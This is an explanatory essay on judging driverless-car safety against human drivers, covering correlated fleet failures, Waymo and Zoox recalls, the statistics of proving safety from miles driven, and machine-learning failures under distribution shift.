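*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring shared failures by comparing how often every system failed the same individual with how often this would happen if the systems erred independently. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, while the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems that classify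 text, images and speech. When an individual system became more accurate, the share of cases that every system got wrong seldom fell. This suggests that lowering the average error rate will not reliably reduce correlated errors.

A shared model can lower the quality of decisions even when nobody is shut out everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for firms that compete for the same applicants. Suppose one of three applicants is excellent, and two firms each hire one person, in random order. An algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. Each firm's own recruiter is worse, ranking her first only 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 25 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, she gets a job 80 percent of the time, missing out only when it ranks her last.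 If both use their recruiters, she gets a job 81.25 percent of the time, because the second recruiter judges her independently and may notice what the first one missed. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both will adopt it.

Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies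 had built them on different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies are older than the current models, whose errors are even more alike if the trend has continued.

A lower error rate is a weak remedy here. If the shared software in the example wrongly rejected 5 percent of qualified applicants instead of 10, it would still shut 500 people out of every job. If the software's error rate stayed at 10 percent but one of the ten employers switched to an independent process with the same rate, only 100 people would be shut out. Even if that employer's process erred twice as often as the software, 200 would be. The standard that fits this problem is a limit on how many institutions may rely on one judgment, or a right to a second assessment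 that does not use the same model.

### One correction for the whole fleet

Defenders of machines can argue convincingly that whatever spreads a fault to every car also spreads the correction. On April 20, the day the creek swept away the car in San Antonio, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and the restriction reached all 3,791 vehicles that day. A safety campaign could not change the habits of that many human drivers so quickly.

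Correcting a fault across a whole fleet can prevent many errors. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of meeting an unusual situation and handling it badly. The fleet will make this error about once every ten days. If the company corrects the fault ten days after the first error, the fleet will make about two such errors in all. If 1,000 human drivers each learned only from their own mistake, they could eventually make 1,000. On this reasoning, a city should tolerate a shared fault more readily if the company finds and fixes it quickly.

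The flood recall shows that a fleet-wide defect can be hard to fix quickly. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in San Antonio on April 4, 16 days before the restriction, according to WPXI. If the same defect caused both incidents, nearly 3,800 cars carried it for those 16 days. The restriction kept cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, but Waymo had not yet developed a final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11 in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

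Later that month a storm flooded roads in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory, and Waymo cars got stuck again. One car carrying a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution got stuck three times, according to the AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), and remote staff had to reverse it out of the water twice. In San Francisco on November 18, the mayor counted at least five Waymos stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Every car had received the April restriction, but it depended on anticipating the flooding.

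Some faults take longer to correct. Waymo told regulators that its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). The software update began on June 16, 66 days after the first event. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes.

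An update can also introduce a fault. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the school-bus defect was present in its software from the release of August 20, 2025, until that of November 5. The first incident in the company's chronology happened on September 22, 33 days after the faulty release, and replacing the software took another 44 days.

The reply therefore works best for faults that show up one car at a time, as with the school buses, because the first few errors can warn the company before many more occur. It works badly when one event triggers the fault everywhere, because a correction that evening is too late for 100 cars that stopped in the afternoon.

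### Diversity, staged updates and safe stopping

If correlation is the problem, a city could try to reduce it directly instead of demanding a lower average rate. The table applies the earlier harm formula to several versions of the example fleet. In versions with more than one supplier, each supplier has the same number of cars and fails independently of the others.

| Fleet of 1,000 taxis | Average stalls a day | Standard deviation | Expected harm a day |
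|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, r = 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 | 2.02 |
| Same, with half the failure rate | 0.5 | 7.1 | 1.01 |
| Two suppliers, r = 0.1 within each | 1 | 7.1 | 1.52 |
| Four suppliers, r = 0.1 within each | 1 | 5.1 | 1.27 |
| One supplier, r = 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.12 |

Halving the failure rate does the most good here, so lowering the average does help. But the table assumes that the company halves every kind of failure, and in practice it may find single-car stalls easier to prevent than a server outage. Consider the fleet that has about 0.9 single-car stalls a day and a stall of all 1,000 cars once in 27 years. Eliminating the single-car stalls would cut the average rate by nine tenths, which would look like a great improvement to a regulator who checked only the average, but the worst day would be just as likely as before.

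A city that uses several suppliers will have more injuries if the second-best supplier's cars crash much more often than the best one's. Separate suppliers may also have the same weakness, as the language models do, and a storm or power cut affects all of them. Staged updates, which go to a few cars first, limit how many cars a new fault can affect, though a trial shorter than a month might well have missed the school-bus defect.

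Safe stopping deals with the outages more directly, provided the stop is safe for a whole fleet. A single car that halts in its lane when its software is unsure may be doing the cautious thing, but 100 cars doing so on expressways are a hazard. Zhu told Wang that the Wuhan taxis should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. In San Francisco, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy was to let the cars cross dark signals "more decisively", making each car somewhat less cautious so that the fleet would cause less trouble. Requiring fewer errors from each car could have pushed the company towards more confirmation requests and a longer queue.

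A company can also withdraw its cars before trouble starts. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23 with more storms forecast, and the mayor welcomed the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This precaution is sensible while most people have other ways to travel, but if driverless cars did all of a city's driving, the same pause would strand everyone who had to leave a flooded neighbourhood.

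A council worried that one fault could stop many driverless taxis at once would do better to limit how many may block traffic at the same time and how long the company has to clear them. It could test the company by cutting the connection to a group of cars on a closed road. The crash rate doesn't measure this risk, because 100 stalled taxis that injure nobody add nothing to the count of serious crashes.

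Correlation also makes a good record weaker evidence of safety. When the failures of N cars have correlation r, observing the fleet for a day gives about as much information about the failure rate as observing N / [1 + (N − 1)r] independent cars. For 1,000 taxis with r = 0.1, that is about ten cars.

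## How much evidence it takes to show that a machine is safe

Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association wants officials to judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles. A few million miles are enough to measure the rate of ordinary crashes, which happen often, but not the rate of deaths, because Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death. A fleet could drive 20 million miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

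The *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how much a clean record proves. Suppose each mile carries the same small chance p of a serious crash, whatever happened on the other miles. The chance of driving n miles without a serious crash is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a serious crash, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3/n, meaning that a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a record. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how likely such a rate seemed beforehand.

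Human drivers in the example city have 200 serious crashes per billion miles, so a fleet must drive 15 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse. After five million such miles, its rate could still be 600 per billion. The human rate for deaths is 12 per billion miles, so the fleet would need 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse on that measure.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

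The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing the same for reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one. The 275-million-mile figure is still about right, since *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014.

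A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 1 in 20 chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. To have an even chance, a fleet would have to be about 77 percent safer than human drivers. A regulator who requires such a record is therefore asking for machines to be much safer than people, perhaps without realizing it.

Since even a good fleet will eventually kill someone, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than people despite some deaths. If h is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate, the distance is:

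n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that really has the assumed advantage an 80 percent chance of passing. For a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces it to 5 billion, but the fleet then has only an even chance of passing. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, a small advantage takes far more miles to prove. A fleet 5 percent safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

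*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes calculations like these for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance. But for a fleet 90 percent safer than human drivers, the formula gives 70 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet that never killed anyone would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 435 million. The "billions of miles" often quoted from the RAND report therefore apply to machines that are only a little better than human drivers.

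### How the margin shrinks as the miles add up

Suppose the example city wants 95 percent confidence that a fleet has no more serious crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have 10 over 50 million miles. A fleet with the same true rate would have five or fewer about 7 percent of the time, and four or fewer about 3 percent of the time. So the city can allow the fleet at most four, a measured margin of 60 percent. The same calculation for other distances gives these limits:

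| Miles driven | Crashes human drivers would have | Most the fleet may have | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 million | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| 150 million | 30 | 20 | 33% |
| 500 million | 100 | 83 | 17% |
| 5 billion | 1,000 | 947 | 5% |

The city's standard for the true rate is parity in every row. It requires a measured margin only because a small sample can make a bad fleet look good. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the distance driven, so halving it takes four times as many miles.

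A good fleet can also fail the test because the sample is small. A fleet with half the human crash rate would average five crashes over 50 million miles and fail the test 56 percent of the time. Over 150 million miles, it would fail only 8 percent of the time.

The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the company has to show that its fleet is no worse than human drivers, the fleet can have at most four crashes in 50 million miles. If the city has to show that the fleet is worse, it needs at least 16 crashes to do so. With five to 15 crashes, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

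Human drivers never face such a test. Each resident of the example city drives 10,000 miles a year, so one person would need 1,500 years to cover 15 million miles. The city gives a teenager a licence after a short driving test. There is a good reason for this apparent double standard. Millions of people have passed similar tests, and their later crashes are the human baseline, so the city has a fair idea of how a newly licensed driver will do. The first version of a driving system has no comparable record. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, make the related point that a company needs some basis for confidence before its cars have driven far, since it can't afford enough trial driving before mass deployment. It is therefore rational to ask for more proof from a new machine than from a new driver, at least until the machine has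 a record of its own.

### What Waymo's record proves

Waymo's own figures imply about three serious crashes over 271 million driverless miles, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could have affected so small a number a good deal. The 95 percent interval for the true average over that distance runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent compared with human drivers. In the example city, this would mean between 2 and 30 serious crashes a year instead of 200.

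Chance therefore can't explain Waymo's advantage, but the record doesn't quite prove that Waymo is 90 percent safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly that much safer would average 5.8 crashes over this distance, and it would have three or fewer about 17 percent of the time. Waymo would have to drive about 90 million more miles without a serious crash to prove the 90 percent margin. It may do so soon, since *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total for four cities as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and by June Waymo had driven about 92 million more there.

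To show that it has 99.9 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 14 billion miles without one, which would take roughly 75 years at Waymo's recent pace. A city that set this limit would in practice be banning driverless cars or trusting the company's word that they met it.

The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo reports no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles of driving in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15 percent of the time.

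These are a company's figures about its own product, so an outside check is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the 68 percent that Adkins cited, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Allowing for chance, the Waymo rate is between about 60 and 76 percent lower.

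The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective, but their count includes the doubtful cases. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to overlook some 140 reportable Waymo crashes to create the whole gap. Their study also found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which is close to the 82 percent Waymo gives on a similar measure for its longer record.

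Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had a little over two crashes in that distance at the average rate for the four cities. If Waymo had two, its true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the observed rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

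### Limits of the comparison

In some cities, the choice of baseline affects the result more than chance does. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS report 35 percent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference comes from the kind of crash they counted. But the IIHS researchers also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and denser neighbourhoods usually have more crashes per mile. Waymo's method is fairer to a taxi that works downtown, but it relies on a statistical adjustment that the public can't easily check, even though Waymo publishes the data.

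Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo also says that its cities get little or no snow and that it can't yet adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Some omissions make Waymo look worse by comparison. For example, it has not raised the human figure for serious crashes to account for those never reported to police.

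Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data on human drivers work the same way. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not qualified to drive, and it stopped in the right lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle appears to have hit the Waymo, so Waymo's rules would exclude the crash even if it had not happened on a freeway. Human drivers also cause crashes without touching anyone, so the rule favors Waymo only if its cars do this more often. They may, because Understanding AI found that Waymo's mistakes were nearly always ones of excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

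The evidence is weakest on deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. Under the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would be barely enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower, and a record with one death would not be enough. Waymo cites other evidence, including a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. It is reasonable to expect a fleet with far fewer serious crashes to have fewer deaths too, but nobody has yet measured this.

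The comparison can't be made for other companies. They have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough of its mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate. A city could fix this by making mileage reports a condition of a licence, which would cost the companies very little.

### Using evidence from before the road

The problem is much older than driverless cars. In 1993, the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone could not establish the very high reliability expected of some safety-critical software, because the tests would take far too long. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, Bayes' theorem gives only a one-half chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. A failure-free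 test therefore supports a forecast only about as long as the test, and anyone who wants to claim much more needs another kind of evidence.

For driverless cars, that evidence could include simulations, checks on simple backup systems that can bring the car to a stop, and the records of similar vehicles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) shows how to combine it with road miles. The method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, requires only a partial opinion from assessors, such as "we are 90 percent sure that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". It then assumes the worst about everything the opinion leaves open. Here, it assumes that if the car misses its goal, it is only just worse than a human, because such a car is the hardest kind of bad car to detect.

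The calculation then compares two possible cars. The good one would almost certainly drive n miles without a death, while the bad one would do so with probability e^(−pn), where p is the human death rate. Each mile without a death therefore raises the odds that the car is the good one. A regulator who starts out 90 percent confident that the car is good has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95 percent, which takes 69 million miles without a death. Starting at 10 percent, it takes 476 million miles. Starting at 50 percent, it takes about 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure, so relying on that figure is much like starting out thinking that the car is as likely to be bad as good.

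This is better than treating a company's engineering as no evidence at all, but it moves the dispute to how confident we should be at the start. A company will say 90 percent and a sceptical regulator may say 10 percent, which changes the required distance by about 400 million miles. The method also requires far more driving once the fleet has had deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a fleet with 43 deaths would need about 79 billion miles to show that it is 20 percent safer than human drivers, even with a starting confidence of 90 percent. The RAND calculation requires 5 billion.

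### Software updates and old evidence

These calculations all assume that a car's past record applies to its future driving, but a software update partly changes the driver. The crash data in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cover June 2025 to April 2026, when Waymo's cars drove an estimated 116 million miles on three main software versions. If the versions shared the miles equally, each drove about 39 million. Human drivers would be expected to have about eight serious crashes over that distance, so a version with three or fewer could be shown from its own record to be no worse than human drivers on serious crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have less than half a death over the same distance, so no version drove far enough to show anything about deaths.

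Waymo pools miles across releases because each release alone would have too few to analyze, and it uses separate tests to decide whether each new release is safe. The pooled results show how well the company has done on average, but they may hide a new fault. The school-bus fault caused no crashes, so it did not affect Waymo's crash rate.

Throwing away the old record after every update would be a mistake too, since most of the software is the same and updates often fix faults. The old record is worth more the surer we are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for an old version that had driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance that a regulator with 90 percent starting confidence needed. The new version needs no miles of its own if it is certainly no worse, and about 19 million if there is a 1 percent chance that it is worse. If the chance is 20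 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

The regulator had a direct reason to trust the old version's engineering, but it is only 80 percent confident that nothing got worse in the new one. That is why the new version seems, absurdly, to be penalized in the last figure for having a good predecessor. A company with direct evidence about the new version should do better, but saying only that the update probably did no harm is not enough.

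Changes in driving conditions also weaken old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that has driven through a winter without failing and then has to show that it is safe in summer, with the same software. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no harder, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. These numbers come from invented assumptions and a method designed to be pessimistic, but they suggest that old evidence can still count, though for much less than the same amount of new evidence.

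A city can also let a company build up its evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company expands only as far as its safe record supports. In a simple version based on the rule of three, the highest plausible rate of serious crashes after n clean miles is 3/n, so the fleet should cause at most three on average over another n miles. A city could let a fleet with five million clean miles drive another five million, then ten million, then 20 million, and risk about three serious crashes at each stage. Human drivers would cause one, two and four over the same distances, so by the third stage the city would be risking fewer crashes than it already accepts from people. This works only while the crashes are independent, because one fault across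 the fleet could cause many more than three at once.

### Whether uncertainty justifies a stricter standard

So far, uncertainty gives the example city a reason to ask for more evidence, but not a reason to set a fleet's limit below 200 serious crashes a year. If the city adds a margin only because it lacks data, that margin shrinks as the data grow.

Even the measured margin is open to dispute, because a fleet that falls short of it may still be safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet has had six serious crashes over 50 million miles where human drivers would have had ten. It fails the 95 percent test, but anyone without a prior opinion should think it is probably safer than people. If the city turns it away, more people will probably get hurt. Kalra and Paddock call this mistake "perhaps less concerning to stakeholders" than approving a dangerous car, but warn that it prolongs the risks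 from human drivers. Insisting on 95 percent confidence makes sense only if wrongly approving a fleet is about 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing one. Yet an injury caused by a human driver whom the fleet would have replaced is just as bad as one caused by the fleet. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the fleet could have had nine crashes and still passed.

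The case for 95 percent is stronger if the company chooses which figures to publish, or if most new systems turn out to be worse than their makers claim. Both are reasons to start out sceptical, and the way to address them is with outside evidence like that from IIHS.

The city can justify a margin in the true rate only if it cares about something besides the expected number of crashes. It might, for example, be averse to risk. Suppose a fleet is equally likely to cause 100 or 300 serious crashes per billion miles, so that on average it matches human drivers. A cautious council might refuse the fleet because of the 300, but it could instead let the fleet drive 100 million miles first. Human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over that distance, and the fleet would have about 10 or about 30, which is also 20 on average. The council would then almost certainly know which fleet it had, and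 could keep a good one and remove a bad one. The uncertainty is therefore a reason to run the trial, because refusing at the start would give up an even chance of preventing 100 serious crashes a year.

This reasoning fails if the decision is hard to reverse. If residents have sold their cars and the bus company has closed its routes, the city may be stuck for years with a fleet that causes 300. Before the city becomes that dependent, it has good reason to want an expected rate somewhat below 200, since waiting for more data would protect it from a bad commitment. The size of this margin depends on how quickly the data would arrive and how long the commitment would last. For a taxi service that the city can suspend overnight, the margin should be close to zero.

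The strongest case concerns *tail risk*, the chance of a rare outcome much worse than the average. Ordinary crash data are almost no help in estimating it. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and no fleet has yet caused hundreds of serious crashes in a day. But six years without such a disaster rule out only a yearly chance above about 39 percent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the early fleets were too small to cause one. It would take about 150 years without such a disaster to show that the yearly chance is below one in 50.

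So the city has to guess the chance of a disaster, and that guess determines how much safer than human drivers the fleet must be in ordinary driving. Suppose a disaster would mean 500 serious crashes. If the council puts the chance at 10 percent a year, it should expect 50 extra crashes annually, so the fleet would be safer than human drivers only if it had fewer than 150 ordinary crashes a year. Its true rate of ordinary crashes would have to be more than 25 percent below the human rate, and no amount of ordinary driving would reduce that margin. A fleet with 180 ordinary crashes a year would be worse than human drivers if the chance of a disaster were above 4 percent. At Waymo's measured rate, the fleet would have about 10 ordinary crashes, and the chance would have to be above 38 percent. The safer a fleet is in ordinary driving, the less accurate the city's guess has to be.

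But as with the stalled taxis, a lower average doesn't make the worst day less likely. The council could instead limit how many taxis run the same software release. If one fault could then cause at most 100 serious crashes, a 10 percent chance of such a fault each year would add at most 10 crashes to the yearly average, and the limit on ordinary crashes could rise from 150 to 190.

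## Failures in unfamiliar conditions

When a teenager takes a driving test, the examiner usually sees a few miles of ordinary streets in daylight. The licence also covers fog, snow, freeways, roadworks and police officers who wave traffic through red lights. The example city accepts this because people who drive those few miles well usually have many other abilities that the examiner never checks. They can recognize a fire engine of a kind they have never seen, and they know why they shouldn't drive into smoke. A driving system could complete the same route perfectly without being able to do either. This suggests another argument for treating machines more strictly:

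1. A test is evidence about untested conditions only if doing well in the test usually goes with doing well elsewhere.
2. The two go together much more reliably in people than in machines.
3. So the same test result is weaker evidence of safety for a machine than for a person.

The risk of failure in unfamiliar conditions is a reason to require more proof or a different test, not a lower limit on crashes. More miles in the same conditions won't provide that proof, because 15 million crash-free miles in sunshine are almost no evidence of how a car will drive in snow.

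### How a machine can pass for the wrong reason

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a company trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Human drivers face such differences too, but machine learning has a particular weakness. Training adjusts an image-recognition network to label as many training pictures correctly as possible, so the network can learn to rely on any feature that tends to accompany the right label, even one unrelated to the label's meaning.

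Suppose a network learns to tell closed lanes from open ones using 500 pictures of each, all taken in one town. A trailer with a flashing arrow appears in 490 of the closed lanes and five of the open ones, so a network that looks only for the arrow gets 985 of the 1,000 pictures right. If looking for cones would get only 970 right, training will favor the arrow. Testing on new pictures from the same town won't reveal the problem, because the arrow is just as common in them. But if only 100 of 500 closed lanes in the next town have an arrow, the network's score there falls from 98.5 percent to 59.5, while a network that looked for cones might still score 97.

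Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, a network recognizes cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on photographs altered in twelve ways, for example by rotating them, lowering the contrast or adding noise. People did better on nearly all of the alterations. Networks trained on one alteration beat people on that one but did very badly on others. Training on random black and white dots did not even help with another kind of random noise.

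People have also had practice, since everyone has looked at things through rain and fog, but that may not fully explain how well they cope with unfamiliar conditions. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that people also cope with artificial distortions that they are very unlikely to have seen before. It suggests that people may see noise as a layer in front of the object, while a network may treat it as part of the object's texture.

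Even a small change in the pictures can make image-recognition networks less accurate. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) made a new version of a standard image-recognition test by repeating the steps that had produced the original. The networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, even though these had not been distorted. The networks that had done best on the old test still tended to do best on the new one. A test score can therefore be a good way to choose between two machines and still overstate how well either will do in use.

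These networks are old, and it is harder to say whether the gap has closed since. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses the 2018 pictures and about 83,000 human judgments of them to compare which objects people and networks mistake for which. But its three standard networks date from 2014 to 2016, so it can't show how today's systems would do. Even if a network matched people's average score, it could be failing on different pictures. For driverless cars, recalls are better evidence, because they concern systems now on the road.

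### Roadworks and smoke

In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove into a freeway construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area, and police chased it. Slade told CBS News, "There were lights going on. Police in the distance, and it sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that its cars had entered construction zones that spring because the software failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The arrow example could therefore explain only part of the problem, because a car that recognizes a closed lane may still enter it to avoid another hazard.

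Waymo took its cars off freeways after the May entries and recalled the 3,871 that could drive there without a human driver. A software update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Every affected car had the update by June 29, and Waymo began taking riders on freeways again on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The fault had not shown up in crash data. At the time of the recall, federal records showed only four incidents involving Waymos on or near freeways in the Phoenix area, none of them in a construction zone.

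The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On November 6, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive to keep them away from such lanes, but three more entered on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped its freeway service in other states as well. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

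None of the 11 autumn entries caused a crash or an injury. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so the count alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars do it more often. The recurrence is stronger evidence for the argument's second premise than the count. Waymo had examined the earlier failures, changed the software and tested it in simulation, but the company still misjudged which closures its cars could handle, and an outside examiner with a short test would have done no better.

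In the other case, on June 20, 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company, came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed out. Nobody was hurt. Zoox found no other event of this kind, but it recalled the software on all 105 of its cars and released an update on July 15.

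A single event can't establish a rate, and some human drivers might have entered too, since firefighters had not yet put out cones. But most would have taken thick smoke alone as a warning, even if they had never practiced driving near a fire. Cities rely on that kind of general knowledge when they license new drivers.

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA told developers of self-driving cars that the cars had to be able to deal with police, firefighters and paramedics at work, and wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" An individual driver may seldom come across a fire scene, but a fleet that drives millions of miles will do so regularly.

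### Errors that other people don't expect

Critics of machines often conflate the complaint that machines fail in more situations than people do with the complaint that they fail in situations where nobody would expect it. The second can be true without the first, because a machine could fail in only as many situations as a person does, but in less expected ones.

In May 2026, for example, a Waymo arrived at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car recognized the officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, according to Tiền Phong, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the road ahead was clear, the car drove off without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle. Anyone who had watched it stop would have expected it to stay there, because a human driver knows that an officer hidden by traffic is still there. Waymo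 finished updating the software on November 6, according to The Straits Times in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people form such expectations. Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks, and used them to train a program that predicts how people's beliefs will change. They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models.

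Which model best matched people's expectations depended on how much a wrong answer mattered. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched them best for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, but worst for users who want 99 percent confidence. A more capable model can lead people to trust it with questions it can't answer. Another model, Llama-2, correctly tracked players swapping positions in one soccer puzzle and then failed an almost identical one.

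Vafa and colleagues use a mathematical example to explain how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions on each of the three subjects. People see that the first model is limited, give it only the arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. They assume the second can do all of mathematics, give it all 300 questions and get 100 wrong answers.

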